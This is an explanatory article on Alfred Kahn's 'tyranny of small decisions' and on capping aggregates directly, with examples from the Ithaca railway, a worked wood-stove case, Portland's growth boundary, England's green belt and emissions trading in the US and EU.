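# Deciding the aggregate directly as a remedy for the tyranny of small decisions

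## Why small choices can add up to an outcome nobody would choose

The tyranny of small decisions occurs when many small choices add up to a large outcome that the people making them would have rejected if asked about it directly. The American economist Alfred Kahn introduced the phrase in 1966, and writers on the environment, elections and public health have since adopted it. For example, a railway may close because travellers take the car or the bus on fine days, or a stretch of coast may lose almost half its marshland because landowners convert one small marsh after another.

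One remedy is to decide the total, or aggregate, directly. A legislature, a regulator or a pair of negotiating parties fixes, or at least examines, the number of acres built on or tonnes emitted before the separate choices go ahead. An upper limit is called a cap, and a lower limit is called a floor. Governments have long applied this remedy to land, air pollution and fisheries. Some cities, unions and legislatures now apply it to artificial intelligence, which firms, hospitals and households also adopt one decision at a time.

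### The Ithaca railway

Kahn taught at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York, and drew the argument from the town's passenger line. The trains were slow and uncomfortable, but they ran all year in all weather, more reliably than any other service. People drove, flew or took the bus on good days and wanted the train on bad ones. Fares did not cover the cost of running it, and the railway withdrew the service. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road*, a short web history of the episode, dates the closure to May 1959 and says the commuters were dismayed.

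Kahn (1966), in *The tyranny of small decisions*, traced the loss of the rail line to a mismatch in the size of the decisions. A traveller's choice about one trip has almost no effect on whether the line survives, so the traveller can reasonably ignore that effect and assume the train will be there next time. The railway makes a single all-or-nothing, long-run decision, and its evidence about demand is the total number of tickets sold. Ticket sales measure what people will pay to ride, but not what they would pay to know that a train will be there in a snowstorm, because nobody sells that assurance separately.

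The voting test follows from this. Suppose 100 consumers each choose option x, and their choices together lead a business to make the large decision X. Kahn wrote, in a passage that Futility Closet quotes, that the same people would not necessarily have voted for X "if that large decision had ever been presented for their explicit consideration".

Kahn's textbook *The Economics of Regulation* gives a stricter version of the test, using money. Each person in the towns on the line asks how much they would pledge every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains. If the pledges total more than these people actually spent on fares, the closure was to that extent a market failure. Kahn thought the pledges would have been higher, though his evidence was introspection. The line would be worth keeping only if the pledges also covered the cost of the trains. Still, a pledge is better evidence than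 a vote, because it costs nothing to vote for a railway that someone else will pay for.

In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, the ecologist Odum (1982) applied the idea to the environment. Hundreds of small conversions destroyed almost half the coastal marshland of Connecticut and Massachusetts between 1950 and 1970. Nobody had planned the loss, and Odum thought the public would probably have voted to preserve the marshes. The Florida Everglades declined in the same way, as people added drainage canals, roads, wells and retirement villages one at a time.

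In Ithaca, the people who made the small choices were also the people who lost the train. A landowner who converts a marsh, however, keeps the whole gain and shares the loss with everyone on the coast, so a vote to stop the conversions would partly be a vote by some people to restrain others. This difference affects whether a limit is paternalistic, meaning that it restricts people for their own good and against their own judgement.

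Kahn and Odum guessed how a vote would have gone. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) came closer to holding one in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They ran experiments with real incentives to measure how much college students valued TikTok and Instagram. By the standard measure of consumer gain, which treats everyone else's use of a product as fixed, both platforms left the students better off. When the economists also counted the harm that a platform's popularity does to people who are not on it, the value turned negative. They call this a product market trap, in which active users of a platform would prefer it not to exist. The study covers only college students and two social platforms, and people who feel left out when their friends are online may be unusually easy to trap. But it shows that people can willingly use a product and still want it gone, the pattern Kahn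 inferred from a closed railway.

### Kahn as a deregulator

Kahn's own career is a reason to be cautious about treating all this as a case for planning. In 1977 he became chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that had controlled fares, routes and entry for US interstate airlines since 1938, and he began dismantling its powers.

The fault he found there resembled the one in Ithaca, in that individual purchases had added up to an outcome the buyers might well have rejected. Kahn (1979), in *Applications of Economics to an Imperfect World*, explained that airlines, unable to compete on price, competed on service, mainly by scheduling more flights. This left planes emptier and raised the cost per passenger, which then seemed to justify the high fares. In a July 2010 interview published by the Cato Institute, Kahn said that airlines filled an average of 51.3 percent of their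 seats in the decade before 1976. Passengers never had the chance to choose between half-empty planes at high fares and full planes at low ones, because no airline could offer the latter.

This time, though, regulation had narrowed the choice, and the remedy was to widen it. Kahn let airlines cut fares and enter new routes, and let the number of flights and the level of service follow from that. He had begun as a gradualist, but told his interviewer he came to see that "you can't manage the process". In the 1979 lecture he complained that opponents wanted a complete forecast of the deregulated industry before they would allow deregulation, yet were content to leave every detail to a board that admitted it could not make such forecasts.

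Kahn had seen clever schemes go wrong, including his own. In *Alfred E. Kahn, 1917–2010*, their 2013 survey of his career, the economists Joskow and Noll describe his plan to set a low price for natural gas from old, cheap sources and a high price for new gas. He wanted to limit producers' windfall profits without encouraging waste. The federal regulator adopted the plan, but the companies downstream charged customers a blend of the two prices, which did not reflect what additional gas would cost. Regulation of gas prices ended in serious shortages.

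Joskow and Noll report that after deregulation most of the new airlines soon went bankrupt, one or two carriers came to dominate many large airports and charged more there, and some small communities got less service at higher prices. Economists who had studied the industry beforehand foresaw little of this. Kahn still called the reform a "nearly unqualified success" in 2004, citing lower fares, more traffic and fuller planes.

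The airline story is closest to the railway in the case of flights to small and isolated towns, on which Congress had decided to spend up to $100 million a year. Kahn saw no point in fighting that decision and granted that there was some case for it, since linking the country together has benefits that ticket sales do not capture. He objected to the method, which was essentially to make up the losses of the airlines that held the routes. He wanted the Board to specify the service it wanted and buy it from whoever could fly it at the lowest cost. Congress would decide how much service there should be and leave competition to determine who supplied it, a division of work that several of the better-designed limits on aggregates share.

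### A worked example

A hypothetical town of 1,000 households, each free to install a wood stove, shows what a direct decision can gain and how it can fail. If the households are ranked from most to least keen on a stove, the nth household gains 20 − 0.02n dollars a year from having one, so the keenest gains almost $20 and the last gains nothing. The smoke from each stove spreads evenly over the town and does $8 of harm a year in total.

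A household that installs a stove therefore bears 0.8 cents of the harm from its own smoke, and its neighbours bear the rest. Almost any gain is larger than 0.8 cents, so about 1,000 households install stoves. If n households install stoves, starting with those that gain most, the gains come to roughly 20n − 0.01n² and the harm to 8n. The town's net gain is 12n − 0.01n², which is highest at 600 stoves.

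| Limit | Stoves | Gains to owners | Harm from smoke | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| Cap of 600 | 600 | $8,400 | $4,800 | $3,600 |
| Cap of 200 | 200 | $3,600 | $1,600 | $2,000 |

A cap of 600 stoves nearly doubles the town's net gain. A cap of 200 produces the same net gain as no cap, because the stoves it prevents would have been worth as much as the reduction in smoke. A cap below 200 leaves the town worse off than having no cap.

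The voting test gives mixed results. If the ballot offers only stoves for everyone or stoves for no one, 600 households are better off with stoves and the town votes to keep them. If it offers a cap of 600, with the stoves going to the households that value them most, everyone's share of the smoke falls from $8 to $4.80. The 600 owners each gain $3.20, and the 160 households that would have valued their own stove at less than $3.20 are also better off. The cap wins by 760 votes to 240. But the useless cap of 200 would also win, by 520 to 480, because each household gets one vote regardless of how much it gains or loses.

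If the harm rises to $12 a stove, households still install about 1,000, but the town as a whole loses $2,000 a year, and 600 of the 1,000 households would prefer that nobody had one. This is the outcome Kahn had in mind, and it happens without any household behaving foolishly.

### Four choices in every direct decision

Deciding an aggregate directly requires choosing which quantity to limit, what the limit should be, how to divide what it allows, and when to review it.

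Setting a cap starts with choosing what to limit, and what is easy to count is often not what does the harm. An inspector can count stoves, but the smoke does the harm. If the number of stoves is capped, households may buy bigger ones, burn more wood in each, or go back to open fires that the rule does not mention. This is called displacement, which means that activity moves to a place, firm or method that the limit does not cover. A cap on smoke would limit the harm directly, but somebody would have to measure the smoke at every chimney.

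The cap needs less precision than the table might suggest. At a harm of $8 a stove, any cap between 200 and 1,000 is better than none, and a cap of 500 or 700 still yields $3,500, so only a large error would do much damage. The town could instead charge $8 for each stove and let the number settle at about 600, but it would then have to know the harm. One of the main objections to the whole approach is that an authority may not know enough to choose a level within the useful range.

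The rule for allocating a capped total can matter as much as the level of the cap. Suppose the town limits stoves to 600, hands out the permits by lottery and forbids resale. The winners are a random mix of keen and indifferent households, so their average gain is about $10 instead of $14. The owners gain $6,000 in total, but the smoke still does $4,800 of harm, leaving a net gain of $1,200, which is worse than having no cap. If winners may sell, the keenest 600 households end up with the permits at a price of about $8, and the net gain returns to the full $3,600. At that price the permits are worth $4,800 in total, so the town can also expect a dispute over whether to auction them, give them away equally or reserve them for households that already own a stove.

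A town also has to decide when to review its cap. Suppose cleaner stoves reach the market and the harm falls from $8 to $4. The best number of stoves rises to 800, and the old cap of 600 is now no better than having no cap. The town can put a review date in the rule, or it can set a trigger, a value of the aggregate fixed in advance at which a review or a limit begins. Triggers matter most where the outcome is hard to undo. A review of the Ithaca line after the trains had stopped would have come too late, and Odum could not see how anyone would reverse the damage to the Everglades.

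All four choices presuppose somebody with the authority to make them and the will to use it. Odum wanted stronger decision-makers at the upper levels of government, but observed that such agencies tangle themselves in procedure and end up leaving matters to the lower levels by default. It is also easier for a politician to rule on a single tract of land than on a plan for a region. Eight instruments represent different ways round that difficulty:

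- A growth boundary is a line on a map beyond which planners refuse most new building, as around Portland, Oregon, or in England's green belt.
- Under cap and trade, a government fixes total emissions and issues allowances, each a right to emit one unit, which their holders can sell.
- A fishing quota gives its holder a share of a total catch that a regulator sets for the season.
- In a programmatic review, an agency assesses a whole class of projects, such as solar plants on US public land, before it judges any one of them.
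- A precommitment is a decision made now that makes a later choice harder or costlier, such as a carbon budget, an AI company's safety pledge, or a sunset clause, under which a law expires on a set date unless legislators renew it.
- Technology assessment is organised study of a technology's wider effects, made to inform legislators or the public.
- In industry-wide bargaining, unions and employers settle the terms of automation for a whole trade, as they have tried to do in Hollywood and on the docks.
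- A ban sets the cap at zero for one use of a technology, such as facial recognition by city agencies.

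## Drawing a line around cities: Portland's growth boundary and England's green belt

A growth boundary limits the land a city may build on. Without one, each farmer at the edge of a city decides separately whether to sell to a developer, and every new housing estate makes it harder to farm next door.

Metro, the elected regional government for the Portland, Oregon, area, must check at least every six years whether its growth boundary leaves enough room for the next 20 years. English ministers, by contrast, intended the green belt, the protected countryside around London and several other cities, to be permanent.

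### Oregon's planning law

Oregon's first statewide planning law, passed in 1969, required cities and counties to write land-use plans that met ten state goals. The law gave the state no criteria for judging the plans, and some counties complied only nominally, as the historian Abbott recounts in *Senate Bill 100*. Still, 55 percent of voters supported the law in a referendum around the time of the 1970 election. Nobody had yet drawn any boundaries, so they were voting for planning in general.

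The stronger law, Senate Bill 100, followed in 1973. It created a state commission to write the goals and check every local plan against them. Abbott gives most of the credit to Hector Macpherson, a state senator and dairy farmer, who argued that planning would protect what farmers had invested in their farms. His argument softened the demands of farmers who wanted to keep the right to sell to developers. Support was still regional. The bill won the votes of 49 of 60 legislators from the Willamette Valley, where most of the growth was, but only nine of 30 from the coast and the east. To pass the bill, its sponsors gave up direct state control over "areas of critical state concern" and left counties to coordinate local plans.

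Every urban area in Oregon must now have a growth boundary. Oregon Encyclopedia's *Urban Growth Boundary* describes the aim as making development choices "intentional and public rather than piecemeal". The policy addresses much the same problem that Kahn complained about in his railway example.

The law sets a minimum for the land inside the boundary as well as a limit. Under the state statute reproduced in Public.Law's *ORS 197A.350*, Metro must show at least once every six years that this land can accommodate estimated housing needs for 20 years. The boundary therefore limits how far ahead of demand Portland can spread, and in which direction, but does not fix the city's final size. The forecast is very important because a higher estimate of future households can justify a larger boundary. Metro added 18,867 acres in 2002 and about 2,100 in 2018.

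### Two votes on property rights

Oregonians have voted on the costs of this system too. In 2004 they passed Measure 37 with about 61 percent of the vote. If a land-use rule adopted after an owner acquired a property had reduced its value, the government had to pay the owner or waive the rule. Most governments lacked the money, so they nearly always waived the rule. Owners filed around 7,000 claims, many of them for housing on farmland outside the boundaries.

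In November 2007 voters passed Measure 49, which cut those rights back. Most claimants could build up to three houses, some up to ten, and none could use a claim to build shops or factories. The Oregon Encyclopedia puts the vote in favour at 62 percent.

Roughly three-fifths of voters loosened the system in 2004, and about three years later a similar share tightened it again. One explanation, which fits Kahn's argument well, is that the 2004 question was whether the state should treat an individual owner fairly, while by 2007 voters could see what thousands of owners' claims added up to. But Measure 49 also offered most claimants something, and a different set of people may have voted. Still, the two results suggest that support for a limit depends on whether the ballot shows people the total effect or a single case.

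### The 2024 decision on Sherwood West

In Metro's most recent full review, in December 2024, its council voted to add about 1,291 acres to the growth boundary in an area called Sherwood West, next to the city of Sherwood, south-west of Portland. The council required Sherwood to plan for at least 3,120 homes, or 9.2 per net acre, reserve two industrial sites of at least 50 acres each, and make an inventory of fish and wildlife habitat.

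Additions of more than 100 acres to the boundary need state approval. Ten people and groups objected to one such addition, and the state planning director answered them in April 2025 in a 99-page order, the Oregon Department of Land Conservation and Development's *Director's Decision on Metro Urban Growth Boundary Amendment*. Their objections contained 49 separate points. The director ruled 11 invalid, all but one because the objector had not cited a specific legal provision, and rejected the other 38.

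The central dispute was whether the region needed the land. 1000 Friends of Oregon, a group that campaigns for the planning system, argued that Metro could meet the need inside the existing boundary. A resident, Ron Bunch, argued that Metro's population forecast was too high. Housing Land Advocates complained that the plan did too little for housing and that Sherwood was the wrong place to expand. Others raised concerns about farmland, wetlands, carbon emissions and fair housing.

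Several objectors also criticized how Metro had chosen the site. Sherwood was the only city that had submitted a plan for new land in 2024. Metro's staff compared other areas of urban reserve, which is land set aside for future growth, but the objectors said the staff did this only after settling on Sherwood West. The objection matters because a regional review loses much of its value if it considers only the places where a city has already asked to grow.

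Under state law, the director had to decide only whether Metro had followed the rules and had "substantial evidence", meaning enough for a reasonable person to reach the same conclusion. She did not decide whether 1,291 acres was the right amount, and where the evidence conflicted, the choice was Metro's. This keeps the decision with an elected council, but it also means that the layers of review above Metro add much less scrutiny of the total than one would expect from their number.

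Six appeals followed. The staff report for the state commission's September 2025 hearing, *Appeal of the Director's Decision to Approve Metro's Urban Growth Boundary Amendment* (Bateman, Howard and colleagues, 2025), identified 47 issues and recommended denying all six appeals. The commission issued its final order approving the expansion on March 24, 2026, according to the timeline in *2024 Metro Urban Growth Boundary*, from the Oregon Department of Land Conservation and Development. Three weeks later the opponents appealed to the Oregon Court of Appeals, which had upheld Metro's 2018 expansion. 1000 Friends of Oregon's page on its lawsuits, *Our impact*, still listed the case as pending in mid-2026.

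A decision about land for the next 20 years took more than 15 months from Metro's vote to the state's final approval, not counting the court case or the years Sherwood will need to plan streets and sewers. The delay gives opponents a fair hearing, but it also gives legislators a reason to look for a quicker process.

### Additions outside the review

In 2024, after the state had estimated that Oregon needed more than 550,000 new homes over 20 years, Senate Bill 1537 let each city add land to its growth boundary once under easier rules. *SB 1537 A Staff Measure Summary* (Rancik, 2024) lists the limits as 50 acres for a city with fewer than 25,000 people, 100 acres for a larger one, and 300 acres in total for the Portland area. The limits had been 75, 150 and 600 acres, but sponsors cut them after some senators said they feared for farms and forests, according to the Salem Reporter's *Oregon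 Senate approves $369 million for housing, easier urban boundary expansions*.

To use the shortcut, a city has to show that it has little land left to develop and that many of its households struggle with housing costs. On larger sites, at least 30 percent of the new homes must stay affordable for 60 years. In the Portland area, the new housing must reach 17 homes per net acre, almost twice the density Metro required of Sherwood West.

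Two years later, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 4035* (2026) loosened these terms. It raised the limit for larger cities from 100 to 150 acres and relaxed the test of housing costs. It also opened some farm and forest land to the process for cities with little other land around them. The bill exempted one city, Woodburn, from several steps, including the duty to invite competing applications, in return for planning at least 600 homes. Metro may not hold a hearing on any petition under these rules. The provisions expire in January 2033.

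A second law, House Bill 4082, lets cities add up to 50 or 100 acres, depending on their population, for manufactured homes and affordable housing for older people. The cities do not have to show that they need more housing land, as Hammer, Bonini and Marl (2026) explain in the *2026 Land Use Legislation Report*.

Each of these additions is small, and the case for each is easy to understand, but together they could be large. In the Portland area, a 300-acre limit caps the total of the 2024 exceptions, which is a sensible way to allow exceptions without losing control of the aggregate. The rest of the state has only a limit for each city. Oregon has some 240 urban boundaries, so if each grew by 50 acres, the total would be about 12,000 acres, more than nine times Sherwood West. Many cities will not qualify or will not apply, but no law sets a lower limit on the total.

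Industry is also adding to the pressure to expand growth boundaries. The Oregon Department of Land Conservation and Development (2026) estimated that new data centres would need about 9,100 acres, roughly 6,500 of which would have to come from moving boundaries outward. The Oregon Business Council (2026), which represents large employers, argues that the rules make expansions too hard to justify and that official inventories count industrial land that no company could readily use. It says that Oregon had 15 percent of the nation's semiconductor workers but has won only about 5 percent of recent investment in the industry, while Arizona has won about 30 percent. Chip companies consider more than land, and the council has an interest in the outcome. Still, an official 20-year supply of land can contain much less than 20 years' worth of usable land.

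### Farmland and sprawl

The boundary's first purpose was to protect farms and forests, and its record on this seems fairly good. State officials quoted by Whole Community News (2025) said that 182,000 acres of farm and range land and 172,000 acres of forest changed to other uses between 1984 and 2014. The farm and range losses averaged about 6,000 acres a year, in a state where the federal government counted 17.7 million acres in farm use in 1997. We can't tell from these totals how much land Oregon would have lost without the law. Judith Dempsey and Andrew Plantinga addressed that problem in a 2013 study that compared changes in development inside and outside the boundaries of Oregon cities. They found that the boundaries contained development in many cities but had no detectable effect in others.

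Some of Portland's growth moved across the Columbia River to Washington State, which is outside Metro's control. The planning scholar Myung-Jin Jun concluded in 2004 that the boundary had diverted population into Clark County, on the Washington side, and had not clearly slowed suburban growth or reduced driving. The households in the stove example could cause similar displacement by going back to open fires. A boundary that covers only part of a housing market can protect the fields on its own side without making the region less spread out.

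Piecemeal building also continues in Oregon. In Deschutes County, in the centre of the state, 1000 Friends of Oregon says that officials have converted thousands of acres of farm and forest land to housing "piece by piece" and approved hundreds of houses unconnected to farming. The county can defend many of these decisions individually. The local television station KTVZ reported that when the county rezoned 710 acres of farm-zoned land for ten-acre homesites, one commissioner said of the soil that "it grows rocks", and the Court of Appeals upheld the change. The campaigners have therefore changed tactics, and in March 2026 they asked the state commission to order the county to overhaul how it handles all such applications. In June the commission agreed to hear the case.

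### What the line does to prices

Critics have long said that a boundary makes land scarce and housing expensive. In a 2006 study, Jun compared house prices inside and outside the Portland area's boundary and found no significant difference after adjusting for the characteristics of the houses and their neighbourhoods.

Cyrus Grout, William Jaeger and Andrew Plantinga used a sharper method in 2011, a regression discontinuity design. They looked for a sudden jump in value among properties close to the line. Views, travel times and soil usually change gradually, so a jump at the line is probably due to the rule. They found jumps of $30,000 to at least $140,000 on two sides of the city and none on the east side. A line has little effect on values where few builders want to build beyond it, which may explain the eastern result. The method is weaker if planners drew the line along a ridge or a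 river, because the land itself also changes suddenly there.

Neither study measures the boundary's total cost. Suppose houses on both sides would sell for $400,000 without it, but scarcity raises them all to $440,000 because buyers are happy to live on either side. Comparing prices across the line would show no gap, even though every buyer pays $40,000 more. Jun's result is therefore compatible with a large effect on prices, a small one or none.

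A wide gap is also ambiguous. It shows roughly how much more an acre is worth when its owner may build on it. Some of that may be a gain to owners inside the line and some a loss to owners outside, which partly cancel out for society as a whole. The gap also has to be weighed against the harm that building would do to farms, wetlands and public budgets. In the stove example, permits sold for $8 each at the best possible cap, so a positive price did not mean the cap was too tight. A full accounting would also have to include people who never moved to Portland because they could not afford it, and comparisons of properties near the line leave them out.

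### England's permanent belt

England went further in taking building decisions away from landowners. The Town and Country Planning Act 1947 required permission from a local authority for almost all new building. In 1955 the housing minister, Duncan Sandys, sent councils a circular inviting them to mark out green belts that would stop large built-up areas from spreading, keep neighbouring towns from merging and preserve the character of historic towns. Later governments added two aims, protecting countryside and reusing derelict urban land. Green belts now cover about an eighth of England.

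National policy describes openness and permanence as the essential characteristics of England's green belts. A council can move the line when it revises its local plan, but only in "exceptional circumstances". A developer who wants to build inside the belt without such a change has normally had to show "very special circumstances". For most of its history the belt had no counterpart to Oregon's 20-year duty, so population growth alone did not move the line outward. People who could not find a home in the city could move to towns beyond the belt and commute across it.

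The best-known estimate of the price effect covers English planning restrictions in general. Christian Hilber and Wouter Vermeulen (2016) compared how much house prices rose when local earnings grew in places that refused many large housing schemes and in places that refused few. They estimated that prices in 2008 would have been about 35 percent lower without the regulatory constraints. Removing every constraint is not a realistic policy, and the estimate does not separate the green belt from other reasons for refusal. But because it uses prices over whole areas, it avoids the problem with comparing prices on either side of Portland's boundary.

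In December 2024 the government, which had promised 1.5 million new homes in five years, changed the national planning framework. A council that cannot meet its housing need in other ways must now review its green belt boundaries. The framework also created a category called grey belt, which is green belt land, whether or not it has been built on, that does not contribute strongly to checking sprawl, keeping towns apart or protecting historic towns. The category excludes certain protected sites.

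Building on grey belt no longer requires very special circumstances. A housing scheme must be in a sustainable location, and a large one must also follow "golden rules" on affordable homes, infrastructure and green space. The area must also have an unmet need for housing, which usually means that the council cannot show enough sites for the next five years. A council that keeps up its supply of land can therefore still refuse. Tying approval to a shortage brings England closer to Oregon, where a forecast shortage is a reason to move the growth boundary.

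The two systems differ in who considers the total. In Oregon's main review, officials decide how much land the region needs and then where it should go. In England, a council or planning inspector often considers whether a particular field is grey belt only when a developer applies to build on it. The framework does require that a scheme not fundamentally undermine the purposes of the remaining green belt across the whole plan area, but building on a single field hardly ever could, and the same will be true of each field after it. The rule doesn't cap how much land councils and inspectors may release in this way. A cap for each area, like the 300 acres for the Portland area, would let them judge sites individually and still control the total.

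In December 2025 the government put a draft of a new framework out to consultation. The draft would extend the approach by supporting, in principle, housing close to well-connected railway stations, including on green belt land. Because this rule covers a class of places, officials could at least map the stations and estimate the total in advance.

### Zoning and variances

American cities faced the problem of site-by-site exceptions much earlier. Most divide land into zones and specify what owners may build in each, such as detached houses on large plots or shops up to three storeys. A variance is permission to break one of these rules on one plot. A local board is supposed to grant it only where the rule would cause the owner unusual hardship. The board hears from the owner, who has a strong interest in the outcome, and perhaps from a few neighbours. Each variance has only a slight effect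 on the zone, but enough of them can amount to a new zoning plan that nobody voted for. Refusing all of them would be worse, because no code anticipates every steep or oddly shaped plot.

Zoning can also cause a tyranny of small decisions. Each suburb may have good reasons to keep out flats, since newcomers would crowd its roads and schools and could live in the next suburb instead. If every suburb does the same, the region runs short of homes. When a housing market covers a hundred towns, each town's cap is a small decision. This is a strong argument for giving the choice to a regional body like Metro.

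Economists dispute how much this costs. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti (2019) built a model of US cities in which strict housing rules keep workers out of the most productive places, especially New York, San Francisco and San Jose. They calculated that such constraints had lowered US economic growth by 36 percent between 1964 and 2009. Bryan Caplan then found arithmetic errors that made some of their estimated gains from looser rules too small. Brian Greaney argued that the published results depended on more serious mistakes, and that correcting them removed most of the effect. The 36 percent figure is therefore a poor basis for policy. The mechanism is still plausible, since high rents do discourage people from moving to cities where they would earn more, but the size of its national effect is uncertain.

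## Capping emissions and trading the allowances

Portland's planners choose both how much land to release and which fields to include. Under cap and trade, a government chooses only how much pollution to allow in total, and the polluters decide among themselves who will emit it. The United States began using the method in 1995 to limit the sulphur dioxide that causes acid rain, and the European Union (EU) has used it for carbon dioxide since 2005.

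### How the trading works

A cap-and-trade programme runs in five steps:

1. A legislature or regulator sets the total, such as 140 tonnes a year.
2. The regulator issues one allowance for each tonne, and either auctions the allowances or gives them to existing polluters.
3. Firms buy and sell the allowances.
4. Each firm measures its emissions and hands in one allowance for every tonne.
5. A firm with too few allowances pays a fine. The fine must be higher than the price of an allowance, or firms would pay it and carry on polluting.

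Suppose two power plants each emit 100 tonnes a year and their combined cap is 140, so together they must cut 60 tonnes. The first plant can cut emissions for $20 a tonne and the second for $60. If the regulator orders each plant to cut 30 tonnes, the first spends $600 and the second $1,800, for a total of $2,400.

If the regulator instead gives each plant 70 allowances and lets them trade, the first plant can make the whole cut for $1,200. It then emits 40 tonnes and sells its 30 spare allowances to the second plant, which can keep emitting 100. At $40 per allowance, the sale brings in $1,200, which covers the cost of the cut. The second plant pays $1,200 instead of $1,800. Each plant is $600 better off than under equal cuts, and total emissions are the same.

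A regulator who knew both plants' costs could have ordered the first plant to cut 60 tonnes. With trading, each plant's owners need to know only their own costs. The initial distribution of allowances doesn't affect which plant makes the cuts. If the second plant's owners received all 140, they would keep 100 and sell 40, and the first plant would still do all the cutting, though its owners would be poorer.

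The price also indicates how tight the cap is. In a market with many plants of both kinds, an allowance would cost about $20 if the cheap cuts were enough to meet the cap, and about $60 if the expensive ones were needed too. If the cap were above what the plants would have emitted anyway, an allowance would be worth nothing.

### The US sulphur dioxide programme

Congress set up the first large programme of this kind in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which passed the Senate by 89 votes to 11 and the House by 401 to 21. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) traces its history. The first phase began in 1995 and covered the 263 dirtiest coal-fired generating units. From 2000 a national cap of 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level, applied to about 3,200 units. Power companies received their allowances free and monitored their chimneys continuously.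 They faced a fine of $2,000 for each excess ton, and almost all of them complied.

Power plants emitted 15.9 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 1990 and 10.2 million in 2004, even though they generated 25 percent more electricity from coal. Emissions fell to the cap in 2007 and to 5.1 million tons in 2010.

Cheaper coal transport also helped reduce emissions. Congress had deregulated rail freight in 1976 and 1980, around the time Kahn was deregulating the airlines, and shipping low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to power stations in the Midwest became much cheaper. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to the railways and two-thirds to the programme. The programme also let power stations take advantage of the cheaper freight. More than half of the first 263 units complied mainly by switching or blending coal, and only about a tenth installed scrubbers,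 which remove sulphur from the exhaust. A law requiring scrubbers everywhere would have wasted the opportunity to comply by switching to low-sulphur coal.

Estimates of what trading saved range from 15 to 90 percent of the cost of conventional regulation, mostly because economists disagree about what Congress would have done instead. Choices (2005), a magazine of agricultural economics, put the saving at up to $1 billion a year compared with rules that Congress had considered earlier. Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits of the Acid Rain Program*, used a more demanding comparison, a uniform emissions standard that would have achieved the same total emissions. In the published version, they found that trading saved $200 million in 2002, in 1995 dollars.

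They also found a problem that the two-plant example leaves out. A ton of sulphur dioxide does more harm upwind of a city than in open country, but an allowance covered one ton anywhere, so the national cap controlled total emissions and left their location to the market. Plants west of the Mississippi sold allowances to plants in the more populous East. In 2002, trading caused $2.4 billion more damage to health than if each plant had stayed within its own allocation, though slightly less damage than under the uniform standard.

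Congress had set the cap without a credible estimate of the benefits at different levels. It chose roughly the point beyond which further cuts would become much more expensive, and it wanted a reduction large enough to satisfy environmental groups and honour a campaign pledge by President George H. W. Bush. Some economists expected the benefits to roughly equal the costs. Later estimates put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year and the costs at $0.5 billion to $2 billion. Over 95 percent of the benefits came from reducing fine-particle pollution, which harms people's health, and few came from protecting lakes and forests. The gap between benefits and costs makes it very likely that a much lower cap would have been better, but Congress had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) no power to change the cap in response to new evidence.

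The Environmental Protection Agency tried to tighten the cap indirectly. A 2005 rule would have made power plants in many eastern states hand in two extra allowances for each ton they emitted, and the price of an allowance rose above $1,200 in anticipation. Several states and power companies sued. In July 2008 a federal appeals court struck the rule down, holding that the Clean Air Act did not let the agency ignore which states' pollution harmed which others, and the price fell from $315 to $115 in one day. The replacement rule set limits state by state, so plants that had to cut their own emissions had little use for allowances from elsewhere.

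| Year of EPA spot auction | Price per allowance |
|---|---|
| 2004 | $273 |
| 2005 | $703 |
| 2008 | $390 |
| 2009 | $70 |
| 2012 | $0.56 |
| 2025 | $0.01 |
| 2026 | No bids |

According to EPA's *2025 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2025), one bidder bought 250,000 allowances, half of them for use from 2032, for $2,500. Nobody bought any the following year, according to EPA's *2026 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2026).

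The air is still far cleaner than in 1990. EPA credits the overall fall in emissions of more than 95 percent to the programme, later rules and changes in the energy industry (*Acid Rain Program Results*). But the old cap of 8.95 million tons no longer restrains anyone, because emissions could rise more than tenfold before reaching it. Reilly reported in *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* (2026) that coal plants' emissions rose from about 597,000 tons in 2024 to 705,000 in 2025. Experts he interviewed attributed the rise partly to growing demand for electricity, some of it from data centres.

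### Europe's carbon market

In the first two trading periods of the EU Emissions Trading System, the cap was the sum of national plans rather than a total that anyone had really chosen. Each government proposed the number of allowances for its own power stations and factories, subject to the European Commission's approval. A government that was strict with its own steelworks faced all the political backlash but got only a small share of the benefit, so each had a reason to be generous.

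In April 2006, the first emissions data showed that there were more allowances than emissions. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the allowance price, which had passed €30, halved that month. By the end of 2007 the allowances were essentially worthless, because firms could not save them for the next period.

The second period started better, with prices around €30 in 2008. Then the financial crisis closed factories and reduced demand for electricity, and firms could also use cheap credits from projects abroad. The number of allowances had been fixed in advance, so unused ones piled up. By 2013, when a single EU-wide cap replaced the national plans, the surplus exceeded 2 billion allowances, more than a year's emissions, and the price had fallen to about €5.

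The EU's answer was the Market Stability Reserve, which has operated since 2019. Each year officials count the allowances in circulation. If there are more than 833 million, they hold some back from the coming auctions, and if there are fewer than 400 million, they release some from the reserve. They usually hold back 24 percent of the allowances in circulation, so if there were 1.2 billion, 288 million would stay off the market. Since 2023 the EU has also cancelled allowances when the reserve grows too large. It has removed more than 3 billion allowances since then, according to The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026). US law had no comparable way to adjust the sulphur cap.

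The carbon cap also shrinks every year, currently by 4.3 percent of a baseline, rising to 4.4 percent in 2028. Because the baseline is fixed, the cap falls by about the same number of tonnes each year and would eventually reach zero.

Covered emissions fell by 1.3 percent in 2025, according to the verified Commission figures in Marine Link's *EU Emissions Trading System Sustains Downward Trend in Emissions* (2026). They are now about half their 2005 level, and the 2030 target is a 62 percent reduction from 2005. The fall in 2024 was much larger, at 5 percent, according to Agence Europe's *ETS*. Emissions from coal power fell by 6.8 percent, but electricity generation from gas rose by 11.4 percent, according to The Brussels Times's *EU carbon market cuts emissions more, but fossil fuel use rises* (2026).

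### What the cap itself achieved

The Commission's announcement credited the trading system with halving emissions in the sectors it covers. That is too generous, since a deep recession, subsidies for wind and solar power, and the loss of some heavy industry also cut emissions. Similarly, Germany's Federal Environment Agency, in *European emissions trading*, attributed most of a 5.5 percent fall in German industrial emissions in 2025 to the weak economy.

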